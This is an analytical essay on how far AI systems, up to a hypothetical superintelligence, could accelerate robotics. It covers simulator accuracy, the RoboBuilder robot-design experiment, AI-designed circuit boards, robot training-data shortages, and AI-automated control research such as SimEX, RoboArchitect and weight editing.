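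A search program favours false passes, whereas the table treats them as random. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the model. The same can happen with robot bodies. If a simulator overestimates the grip of rubber on wood, the search will favour robots that depend on that grip. Even random errors distort the choice of a winner. If designs differ as much in simulator error as in real merit, and the two are independent and follow bell curves, then on average half of the winning design's apparent lead is error.

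In Nehme, Nam and colleagues' *RoboBuilder* (2026), none of the first 15 robots that passed in simulation worked when built. After the simulator had learned from measurements and videos, 66% of the robots that passed worked. World models can also be wrong about what will work. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

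If a second simulator's errors were independent of the first one's, requiring designs to pass both would cut the false-pass rate in the original example from 2% to 0.04%, and about 96% of the designs that passed would work. But real simulators share too many approximations for their errors to be independent. Abuelsamen sorts simulators into a few families by how they treat friction, and two from the same family tend to make the same kind of mistake. Physical tests don't rely on these approximations, so a single failure can expose a false assumption that let thousands of similar designs pass.

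### Could a superintelligence write a near-perfect simulator?

Much of the error in current simulations remains because people have not yet done the work to remove it, and a superintelligence could probably remove a good deal of it. Abuelsamen found no paper that reports how deeply a simulated fingertip sinks into an object it is gripping, even though the outcome of the grasp depends on that contact. Building better contact models is an intellectual problem, and so is designing neural networks that learn to correct what the equations miss. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one such network that added missing aerodynamic forces to a simulator of fast drone flight.

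Skilled programming also makes simulators faster. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that MuJoCo's newer graphics-card version ran a humanoid with full self-collision 17 to 50 times faster than the older one on the same card. The older version checks every pair of parts for contact, while the newer one skips pairs too far apart to touch. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* advertises speedups of 252 and 475 times on other tasks and hardware, though NVIDIA is describing its own product.

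In *Agentic Real2Sim*, Chen and colleagues ran their system with four language models, which rebuilt between 37 and 48 of 100 recordings. The most expensive, GPT-5.4, rebuilt 43, while an open model that cost about 3% as much rebuilt 48. They conclude that the remaining problems lie mostly in the vision and simulation tools. But they had restricted the language models to narrow decisions, such as which object to track, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from a superintelligence, which could rewrite the tools themselves.

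The amount of computation needed is a separate limit. Halving the time step doubles the work. To model a part that bends, a simulator usually divides it into small cells, and halving their width makes eight times as many. With many methods the time step must then halve too, so the total work rises 16-fold. Making the cells a tenth as wide takes 10,000 times as much work. With that much extra work, the graphics card that simulated 2.2 hours of robot experience per second would run slightly slower than one real robot. Engineers can avoid much of this by using a rough simulator to screen millions of designs and a detailed one for the few that survive. Computation therefore limits how many designs get a careful test, but it doesn't rule out accurate tests.

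Simulations depend on physical measurements that neither skill nor computing power can replace. Two motors from the same production line differ slightly, and how much play a gearbox develops after a thousand hours depends on its particular materials and lubricant. In the RoboBuilder simulator, a small connecting pin could resist more than five times as much twisting force as the real pin. A superintelligence could infer some of these values from existing data and choose very informative measurements for the rest, but a person or machine would still have to make them. Measuring a part is usually much less work than building a robot, and the results apply to every later design that uses the same part.

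A superintelligence could also work around an imperfect simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator can't copy reality exactly and doesn't need to, because a policy can succeed if it tolerates the differences. They also recommend hardware that is easy to model, such as motors with short, consistent delays. Robots designed to be predictable would need fewer physical tests, though they might not perform as well.

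The 20-year example assumes that simulation replaces half of the testing. That share looks low for walking robots made from well-measured parts, but high for a new kind of hand that has to grip soft objects for years, because simulators are least reliable for that task and endurance tests take real time. A large advance in robot bodies would probably need new materials and mechanisms, which have been measured least, so the share of physical testing should be highest at the start of such a programme and fall as data accumulate.

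## Can AI systems design robot bodies that work once built?

A simulator can only test designs that a person or a program has produced. Programs have generated robot bodies since at least 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published *Evolving Virtual Creatures*. His software assembled creatures from simulated blocks, gave each one a small network to drive its joints, and bred from those that swam, walked or jumped best. None of them were built physically. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved crawling machines made of bars and linear motors, printed the bars in plastic and fitted the motors by hand. In 2020, Sam Kriegman and colleagues evolved designs in simulation and assembled them from frog skin and heart cells, using the beating heart cells as motors.

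Searches of this kind could take days on a supercomputer. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues cut that to seconds on an ordinary computer. Their simulator calculated how each small change to the body would affect its movement, so the program could improve one shape directly instead of evolving thousands of variants. The soft robot they cast from the finished design also walked. Designing the body was no longer the slow step for a very simple machine with one job, but a useful robot has many more parts, which all affect one another.

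### The co-design loop

Most of these programs run a similar loop. They generate a body design, train or write a controller for it, simulate the two together on a task, score the result, and then revise the body, the controller or both.

Training the controller usually takes the most computation, because a body can only score well if its controller moves it well. A long-legged robot with a half-trained controller falls over, and the search may then discard legs that would have worked very well with more training. Some researchers reduce this computation by reusing skills learned with earlier bodies.

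Changing the body is not always worth the trouble. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, tested this on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach targets among obstacles. The search tried to minimise

L = D + λC

where D is the average squared distance between the tip of the arm and the target during the attempt, C is a penalty for collisions, and λ sets how much collisions count. One version of the search adjusted only the controller. The other could also change the lengths of the arm's two segments.

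In an example with a single target, co-design levelled off at a score of about 0.02 within 20 to 30 generations, where lower is better. Adjusting the controller alone took about 100 generations and levelled off at about 0.03. Across many targets, co-design helped most near obstacles and at the edge of the arm's reach. In open space the two methods did about equally well, and in a few places the fixed arm got closer to the target. Because co-design could have kept the original arm, a complete search would never finish with a worse overall score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search either gave up leverage to gain clearance or varied by chance. Their experiment is very small, but it gives a reason to redesign a robot only where its current body hinders it.

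### Why the number of designs explodes

A two-segment arm has only two lengths to choose. A robot made from a box of parts has far more options, and Nehme and colleagues estimate how many for RoboBuilder, their test of AI systems as robot designers. The box holds 132 types of part. If each new part can go in any of 10 free places and face any of 4 ways, there are 132 × 10 × 4 = 5,280 ways to add it. For N parts, the number of assemblies is roughly

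5,280ᴺ / N!

Dividing by N! avoids counting the same robot once for every order in which its parts could be assembled. With 25 parts the formula gives about 10⁶⁸ assemblies, and with 100 parts about 10²¹⁴. Many of these would fall apart or have overlapping parts, so the count is very rough. The timing of the commands to each motor multiplies the count by about 10¹⁶. Even a computer that simulated a trillion robots a second for the age of the universe would examine a negligible fraction of these designs.

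No designer works through such a list. Older search programs made the problem manageable by considering only a small family of bodies that people had defined in advance, such as grids of cubes or trees of limbs. They worked well within that family but could not design anything outside it.

### Language models as designers

A language model has learned from descriptions of gears, cable cars and walking machines, so its first proposal can have some chance of working. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), Fang and colleagues had a language model propose both the robot's body and the reward, the formula that scores its movements during training. A fixed reward can favour one style of movement. For example, a reward written for walking can put a body suited to hopping at a disadvantage. RoboMoRe first generates varied pairs of bodies and rewards, then refines the best pairs by adjusting the body and the reward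 in turn. It outperformed human designs on eight simulated tasks.

*Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) tested physical robots designed by a language model. The robots bend along their whole length, like an elephant's trunk. The researchers built three, including one that curls into a spiral to grasp things and a gripper with three such robots as fingers. All three performed real tasks, although a significant gap between simulation and reality remained. The language model worked within a carefully limited set of possible designs, which probably helped.

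Physical tests of this kind have been uncommon. Nehme and colleagues compare RoboBuilder with eight earlier systems for designing robots or structures. Four of the eight never produced a physical object. Three others did, at least in part, but only static structures assembled from blocks. The eighth, Text2Robot, came closest by printing legged robots that had to walk. None of the eight used the results of real tests to revise a design or a simulator.

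### Four AI agents and a box of toy parts

The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released RoboBuilder in November 2026 to test the whole cycle. Nehme and colleagues gave four AI agents an inventory of about 3,000 toy-brick parts, including gears, axles, wheels, chains and ten motors. The agents were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had to design robots to cross ten obstacles: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty.

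The robots had no sensors for steering. The agent wrote a timed list of motor commands in advance, and the robot carried it out whatever happened.

An agent had 30 simulations for each task. If it failed, it got another 30 and could add a part of its own design, which the researchers would print up to four times. A design passed if its simulated robot reached the goal in time and stayed upright there for five seconds. The robot had to do this from the normal starting position, from 1 mm to one side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. The researchers built every design that passed. Each robot then had to succeed only once in up to three tries on the real course.

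Altogether the agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots. Most of those simulations were for later tasks that called for lighter or faster versions, which nobody built. The researchers assembled 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours, including repairs and tests.

The first simulator relied on published data about the parts and on estimates, and all 15 designs that passed in it failed when built. In 44 tries on the real course, tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of contact. Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements, so the researchers tilted the course boards until a brick slid and hung weights from joints until they gave way. It also compared videos of the failures with the simulations and added missing effects, such as joints peeling apart and the battery weakening under load. The revised simulator correctly predicted 35 of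 38 filmed runs.

New designs were the better test, because the agent had not used them to tune the simulator. Of 86 that passed in simulation, 57 crossed the real course, or 66%. The share fell as the obstacles got harder:

| Difficulty | Tasks passed in simulation | Passing designs that crossed for real | Share of all tasks crossed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 75% |
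| Level 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 of 28 (68%) | 48% |
| Level 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 19 (42%) | 20% |

The last column is more informative because a failure in simulation is still a failure to produce a robot. At level 3, the agents produced a working machine for one task in five.

The results of none of 15 and 57 of 86 also come from two different sets of designs, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the simulator. Still, just a few bench tests and a few dozen filmed runs turned a simulator that was useless for choosing designs into one that was right about two times in three.

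### What the agents knew that a blind search did not

Nehme and colleagues gave two conventional searches the same parts and 30 simulations per task as the agents. One search built robots at random, and the other based new designs on its best attempts. Neither passed any task. With ten times as many simulations, they succeeded in three of 20 attempts at level 1. The searches kept producing vehicles on wheels or tracks, while the agents also designed robots with legs, booms and trolleys that hang from the rope. Two simpler searches, which could only vary the dimensions and commands of an ordinary car, each passed one task.

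The search programs could have been stronger, so the size of the agents' lead is uncertain. The reason for the lead is less uncertain, and it is likely that the stronger agents knew more engineering and so started closer to a working machine. Opus 5.5 passed with its first basic idea in 57% of its runs, whereas Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas and passed the fewest tasks. Across all four agents, only about 4% of revisions replaced the basic idea.

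The models' knowledge was not enough without testing. When the researchers asked each model for a single design without access to the simulator, the best model passed two of 30 tasks. With the simulator, Opus 5.5 passed 24.

A superintelligence would presumably start even closer to a good design, which supports the optimists. But Opus 5.5, the agent that did best in simulation, did not have the highest success rate once its designs were built. At levels 1 and 2, 12 of its 18 passing designs crossed the real course, compared with 15 of 19 from GPT-6 Astra. The difference could easily be chance, and Opus 5.5 also passed harder tasks. Still, the results give no sign that better design ideas make up for the simulator's errors when the simulator stays the same.

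### Learning from a failed robot

When a robot failed on a real course at level 1 or 2, the agent that designed it received the videos alongside the matching simulation. The agent had to identify where they diverged and which part was responsible. It could make a small correction to its simulator, but only if the failed robot also failed in the corrected simulation. It then produced a new design, which had to pass at least three of five simulations that varied motor strength and other uncertain quantities.

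On one bump course, a robot designed by Opus 5.5 had spoked wheels that climbed the ridges in simulation but spun against them in reality. The agent lowered the simulated friction coefficient between hard plastic and the ridges from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated wheels began to spin too. It then replaced the wheels with wheel-legs driven by worm gears, which have separate feet instead of a rim, and the new robot crossed the course.

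One round of this cut failures from 18 to 5. The share of passing designs that crossed the real course at these two levels rose from 73% to 93%. The agents often made large changes. They replaced the mechanism in seven of the nine robots that had failed partway across, and all seven replacements worked.

The new robots faced the same obstacles that had defeated the old ones, so the 93% measures recovery from a known failure, not how often a new design for a new obstacle would work the first time. Nehme and colleagues also did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from the benefit of seeing what had gone wrong. That distinction matters little to an engineer who needs one working machine but more to a long programme, where a corrected simulator can improve every later design.

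RoboBuilder also gives a rough idea of how much time faster thinking would save. The agents' 120 crossing tasks took about 250 hours of running time, or a little over two hours each. Building and testing the resulting designs took about 1.8 hours per robot, not counting the time to print parts. If the agents had worked 100 times faster, that would have only about halved the time for one round of design, building and testing, from about 3.9 hours to 1.8.

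Some of the remaining time was avoidable. The median passing robot had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to assemble, but the design with the fewest pieces for the same task typically had less than half as many. The tasks did not reward easy assembly, so the agents had no reason to aim for it. If they had, they could have shortened the physical work without any new manufacturing technology. They might also have made the robots more reliable, since robots with fewer pieces were more likely to cross the real course.

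### One body for ten jobs

Nearly all these robots were designed for a single obstacle. In a separate task, each agent had 300 simulations to design one robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level. The robot's frame had to be made of printed parts, but it could use a different list of motor commands for each obstacle. Every agent had already solved at least nine of these obstacles one at a time, but on the real courses the four all-purpose robots crossed only 20%, 50%, 60% and 60% of them.

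The robots had crossed only 30 to 60% of the obstacles in simulation, and two of the four did slightly better in reality, so an inaccurate simulator can't explain this result. The robots fell short because the obstacles required conflicting features, and no agent combined all four: clearance under the body for the bumps, a narrow set of wheels for the bridge, a long reach for the wall, and, for the rope, a light frame that could hang from above.

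Dividing the work among agents helped somewhat. The researchers had ten specialist agents each develop several solutions for one obstacle, then had another agent merge their designs. The best variant of this method raised the scores of three of the four models to seven obstacles out of ten in simulation, while Sonnet 5.5 stayed at three. An earlier variant lowered Opus 5.5's score from five to two, and each variant ran only once, so the gains are tentative.

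I think this is a more serious warning for general-purpose robots than the failures on individual courses. A humanoid hand has to be strong, light, sensitive, cheap and easy to repair, and improving one of these often worsens another. A video of a broken finger may show why it broke, but it won't show how to make the finger stronger without making the whole arm heavier.

But better reasoning should help with such conflicts. People have designed cars and aircraft, which balance many more demands than RoboBuilder's ten obstacles impose, so the agents' results reflect their present skill and the time they had. Nehme and colleagues ran all four models at medium reasoning effort.

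### Circuit boards that worked the first time

AI systems have done better at designing electronics. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed. None of the three prototypes needed a correction to its circuitry. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

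Engineers at Diode Computers, a circuit-board company with commercial ties to Anthropic, started with a short description of each device. According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, Claude Fable 5.2 then wrote the specifications, drew the circuits, chose and placed the components, and routed the copper tracks between them. It also designed each device's printable case and wrote its software. Each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day. The engineers built and tested the devices.

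Claude also dealt with problems that involved more than one part of a design. It found that the speakerphone's board would not go straight into its case because a switch would hit the wall, so it told the assemblers to insert the board at an angle of about 25 degrees. For the voice-assistant hub, it calculated that a 25 mm channel leading to a microphone would resonate at about 3.4 kHz, in the middle of the speech range. It proposed a wedge-shaped case with channels of about 10 mm, which raised the resonance to about 8.9 kHz.

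Diario TI reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on Diode's test of placing and connecting components, while Fable 5, two versions earlier, scored 25%. Diode had previously used older models to produce many boards that were 95% complete but still useless. Other companies' models have also improved. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to design a wearable device, though the design needed several rounds of revision before a prototype could be produced. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports that the same model scored 69.3%, plus or minus about ten points, on EEBench, a separate test of electrical engineering.

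All three devices worked, but none of the 15 robots did, even though the AI models in both projects came from the same few months. The parts probably explain much of the difference. A chip comes with a datasheet that specifies its voltages, connections and timing, and software can check a board against the manufacturer's rules before anyone makes it. Toy bricks come with no comparable description of how their joints fail under load. A circuit board also has no moving parts, and its makers have spent decades ensuring that components behave predictably.

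Robots contain many circuit boards, for motor control, power and sensors, so faster electronics design would shorten part of every new robot's development. The boards would still need testing and preparation for manufacturing. The three devices had not gone through electrical validation, antenna tuning, heat tests or certification, and nobody had designed them for mass production. Posch points out that a production board normally has to handle unusual conditions and pass both strict tests and checks by several engineers. Those steps matter more in a robot, where vibration loosens connectors and a heavy arm can fall if its motor controller fails.

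### From toy robots to a durable humanoid

RoboBuilder was harder than ordinary robot design in some ways. Its robots could not detect that they had drifted off course, whereas a humanoid continually corrects its balance, which can compensate for many small errors in a simulator. The joints were weak, and the agents could use only the parts in the box. The agents also had to find a basic concept among 10²¹⁴ possibilities. Humanoid designers can start from a known machine and improve particular parts of it, because companies already make humanoids that walk and carry things.

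In other ways it was much easier. A toy robot weighs a few hundred grams, and mechanisms that work at that size can fail when enlarged. A machine twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much, but its parts have only four times the cross-sectional area, so each part must bear about twice the stress. Falls do more damage for the same reason. Motors also shed heat less easily, because volume grows faster than surface area.

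The biggest difference is how long the robot has to keep working. A RoboBuilder robot had to work for seconds, and it passed if it crossed once in three tries. If tries are independent, a robot that succeeds half the time would pass this test seven times out of eight. Factories need much more reliable robots. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers have to watch about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Even that is little evidence of how reliable the robot will be a year later, when its seals have dried out and its gears have worn.

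Each round also takes longer with a real humanoid. The researchers could take a toy robot apart and rebuild it the same afternoon with bricks they already had, but a new humanoid gearbox may need special tooling, a supplier and weeks of endurance tests. RoboBuilder is therefore better evidence of how many rounds an AI designer needs than of how long each round takes.

The results are encouraging about how many rounds of physical building and testing a superintelligence would need. One round of redesign was enough to repair most of the simpler toy robots, so six rounds is not an absurd number for a better hand or leg. The 20-year example in which AI speeds up research allowed for 24 rounds and assumed that AI might halve them. If a superintelligence needed only six rounds of two months each, the physical work would take one year instead of six years.

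A whole humanoid that has to last is hard to develop quickly, because failures often appear in sequence. Engineers can't find out how a finger joint wears after 1,000 hours while its cable still snaps after 100. Once they fix the cable, the joint may need a different shape, which changes the load on the cable. An AI could predict some of these failures and test the joint and the cable separately at the same time. It would still have to run the finished hand long enough to find failures that appear only when the parts work together.

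## Can AI systems do the research on robot control software?

If a superintelligence can dramatically speed up any part of robotics, it should be control software, because a new version needs no new hardware. But developers still need training data, a working training method and a way to check the result, and only part of that work happens inside a computer.

### How engineers train a control policy

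For imitation learning, a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint during each teleoperated demonstration. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains how such a recording becomes training examples. The network receives the images and joint positions from one moment and predicts the robot's next movements. The training program compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In its simplest form, it minimises

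L = average of ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²

where o is what the robot's sensors recorded, ℓ is the instruction, π(o, ℓ) is the movement that the policy predicts, and a is the operator's actual movement.

A policy trained only to imitate operators has trouble recovering from mistakes. A small error can take the robot into a position that no operator recorded, where the policy's next prediction will probably be worse.

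Developers build a vision-language-action model on a network that has already learned from images and text, so it can connect the word "mug" with the sight of a mug before training on any robot data. Several of the experiments below use π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model of this type. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) uses a version with 3.62 billion parameters. The model plans ten movements at a time by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. The robot carries out the first five, and then the model plans again.

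Reinforcement learning needs a reward formula but no demonstrations. A reward for walking might be the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for energy use and a larger one for falling. If the energy penalty is too high, the robot scores best by standing still. If it is too low, the robot may learn a gait that would wreck its joints. Engineers therefore adjust the formula, train again and watch the result, often many times.

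### How big is the data shortage?

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its data, and finds that the main pool of open robot data holds about 1/200,000 as many as the text used to train a large language model.

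Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so companies have begun to record people instead. Xiaomi (2026) collected data from people using handheld grippers in homes, businesses and factories. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model that learned from people wearing recording devices, and Dyna Robotics (2026) used first-person video. Open robot data is much scarcer. Davison's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that 21 institutions pooled around 2023, contains about 2,000 hours. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* names ABC-130K as the largest open dataset in September 2026.

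| Collection | What it records | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots, mostly in laboratories | About 2,000 |
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,500 |
| *PrimeSim* | 22 robot platforms, from public and private sources | 30,110 |
| Xiaomi | People using handheld grippers | Over 100,000 |
| Generalist | People wearing recording devices | Over 500,000 |
| Dyna Robotics | People, on video | Over 1 million |

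Goldberg's 100,000 years equal about 876 million hours, nearly 900 times Dyna's collection. But the largest collections are growing fast. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours for the company's previous model, and five months later the company had half a million hours. If the largest collection doubled every six months, it would reach 876 million hours in about five years.

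More money could speed up the data collection. About 440,000 people recording 2,000 hours each would finish in a year, and at $20 an hour their wages would total roughly $17.5 billion. A superintelligence could organise this effort, but it couldn't make people do tasks such as folding laundry much faster. The target is very rough, because nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models, or how many hours of human video can replace an hour of robot data.

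The companies' own results suggest that recordings of people do help. As Xiaomi increased the training data, its model's success rate in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*. Generalist first trained GEN-1 without any robot data, then added about an hour of it for each task. The model's success rate averaged 99% across servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor averaged 64%, and a version without the first stage of training averaged 19%. Generalist chose the tasks and admits that others it tried fell short of 99%. GEN-1 also had more data, more computing power and better training methods than its predecessor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the methods alone contributed.

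Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that fine control will still require a large amount of robot data. He expects robots to supply it cheaply once their work covers their cost. But Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that robots have to be useful before anyone deploys them, and that making them useful probably takes a lot of data.

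Goldberg proposes getting around this by starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable. Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years. That is far more than the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of, but nearly all of it shows robots handling packages.

AI can also produce some of the data, either through world models or by operating robots itself. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), policies trained on 20 human and 20 AI-generated demonstrations per task did as well overall as policies trained on 40 human ones. The researchers did not test policies trained on only 20 human demonstrations, so the AI-generated ones may have added little.

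Computing power is less scarce. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects were typically trained with about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The gap was even wider in mid-2025, when its data ended. The largest such robot model from that year took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 0.3% of the approximately 5 × 10²⁶ used for xAI's Grok 4. AI companies could therefore train far larger robot models on the chips they already have. Xiaomi's tests suggest that this would improve performance, but much less than extra data would.

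### From writing rewards to running experiments

Adjusting a reward was an early candidate for automation because it means writing code and reading results. *Eureka* (2023) had a language model write the reward as code, train a simulated robot with it, and revise the code based on the results. *DrEureka* (2024) extended this to the simulator's settings, such as how widely to vary friction. People still chose the training method in both.

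More recent tests give the AI wider control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models a graphics processor and four hours to train policies for simulated legged robots. The models could change the reward, the training environment and the network design. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, and newer Claude models generally did better than older ones. But no model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. On simpler control problems, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote an ordinary control program. Berman and colleagues attribute this to the many interacting choices in training and the longer wait for results.

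*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved this kind of research onto real two-armed robots. AI agents first used human feedback to write programs that put the objects back after each attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The agents then worked alone, reading the literature, forming hypotheses, rewriting the training code and testing the result on the robots. All three agents the researchers compared learned to push a T-shaped block onto a target in simulation, but two failed with a real block.

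Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two. That is a speedup of 2.5 times, whereas it would be 4.8 times with the exponent of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for parallel research. Each robot was also idle more of the time, partly because the agents spent longer reading one another's work. These are small teams on one task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

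ENPIRE's best policies reached a 99% success rate, but the robot could retry up to eight times in each trial. If the tries were independent, a policy with only a 40% chance of success on each try would do as well. Xiao and colleagues reply that recovering from a failed try is a valuable skill. That is true for a robot inserting pins, but much less so for one carrying glasses, because a dropped glass can break.

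### Ten minutes on a real robot

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the need for time on physical robots. An AI agent builds a rough simulator from a photograph of the workspace. It invents practice tasks, looks for weaknesses, and improves a library of functions for seeing, reaching and gripping. A language model then writes a short program for each job using those functions, so the policy is ordinary code instead of a new neural network.

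The robot gets five practice attempts at each task, which take about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, the agent corrects the simulator if it did not reproduce what happened. The agent then tests several possible repairs in simulation and chooses one for the next attempt.

The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on the real robot. They put plates into a container in all ten trials, folded a towel in eight of ten, and scanned barcodes in eight of ten. None of the four competing methods succeeded more than three times. One of them, which followed DrEureka and went from simulation to the robot without practice, succeeded twice.

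Hu and colleagues also ran larger tests in which a second simulator stood in for the real robot. The agent's barcode-scanning programs almost always failed there at first, but they improved sharply after the agent saw one attempt and made one repair. This supports the view that AI can make each physical test far more useful, though a few such tests were still necessary. A person reset the scene between attempts on the real robot, and SimEX has run on only one type of robot.

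### Better code around the same policy

Some failures can be fixed without any training. In Wu, Huang and colleagues' *RoboArchitect* (2026), Claude Opus 5 watched recordings of simulated robots and rewrote the code that determines when to follow the robot's policy and when to move the arm directly. It left the policies unchanged. After at most five rounds, the average score rose from 9.7% to 43.3% on familiar tasks in new scenes, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks that required similar skills.

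Many of the repairs were simple. The new code lifted the arm clear when it jammed, and reached in from the side when a shelf blocked the way from above. It could also record what had worked, noting in one case that a carrot slipped away when the gripper closed at 18% of the carrot's height but could be lifted when the gripper closed at 45%.

The largest gains came where the original policy was useless. On one test, the policy kept its gripper open at every step and scored zero. Opus 5 wrote code that ignored the policy and scored 87.5% in new scenes, compared with 70.8% for a version of the policy with extra training for that test. On a different test, a policy that already had such training went from 27.9% to 27.8% in new scenes.

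We therefore can't infer much from these averages about how much an AI could improve a good policy. They do weaken the argument that robotics needs internet-sized datasets before it can progress, because the agent replaced missing training data with measurements and conventional control code, much as Goldberg recommends. The evidence so far comes from fairly simple handling tasks. Wu and colleagues tested only in simulation and have not yet tried tasks such as turning an object within the hand.

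### Repairing a robot model by editing its weights

An AI can also change the policy itself without retraining it. Zhang, Wang and Lin gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of the policy π0.5, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The robot could turn on a stove, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". GPT-6 Astra traced such failures to the way π0.5 represented unfamiliar words.

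The model stores each word, or part of a word, as a row of 2,048 numbers. GPT-6 Astra moved the rows for unfamiliar words towards those of words that the robot had learned to act on:

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × familiar row

Setting α to 1 replaces the old row completely, and setting it to 0.5 moves the row halfway to the new one. Editing 65 of the 257,152 rows raised success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 failures and caused four new ones. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions did not help, so the gain depended on the direction.

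This fixed the robot's vocabulary but did not teach it any new movements. In 12 of 13 further sessions on other kinds of failure, GPT-6 Astra rejected its own final edit. The one edit it kept brought no significant gain.

Two researchers at Siemens had more success with movement. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026), they had Claude Opus 5.5 look for situations in which a simulated robot repeatedly got stuck, such as hovering just above a bell. Opus 5.5 found artificial neurons that were almost never active and rewired them to trigger a corrective movement in those situations. Three of the five repairs clearly worked. Success rose from 87.3% to 96.7% on the bell task, from 56.5% to 70.5% on hammering a block, and from 67.7% to 84.4% on placing objects in a basket, even though the policy had already had extra training for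 the basket task. Reversing the bell edit made the robot hover more often, which is good evidence that the edit worked for the intended reason.

Each edit changed about 6,000 of 3.35 billion parameters and needed no new demonstrations. Coelho and Solowjow found that the method works best when the stuck state is easy to recognise and a simple movement can fix it. Both teams tested their edits only in simulation, where the robot's hardware never varies.

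### Project Fetch

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight Anthropic researchers, none of them roboticists, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without it. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to retrieve the ball autonomously.

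Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed false information online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude. The experiment shows that AI can help beginners with unfamiliar hardware. But it included only two teams and lasted a single day, which is too little to determine how large the benefit usually is, and it provides little evidence about experts.

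In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. Ten months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

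Opus 4.7 still could not make the robot dog fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but controlled these pushes poorly. A person steering by hand sees the ball drift and adjusts the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to fetch on its own, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

This is strong evidence that AI can quickly do the software work of setting up a robot. It is weaker evidence that AI can do control research, because the dog came with walking software, so Opus 4.7 did not have to develop any.

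### Does progress in general AI carry over to robots?

Optimists can point out that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills before the second phase of Project Fetch. Better general reasoning and programming were apparently enough to improve those skills. SimEX also found that replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate on its simulated barcode tasks from 67% to 82% with the same amount of practice. If such gains continue, a superintelligence would need less data and fewer attempts to teach a robot each new job.

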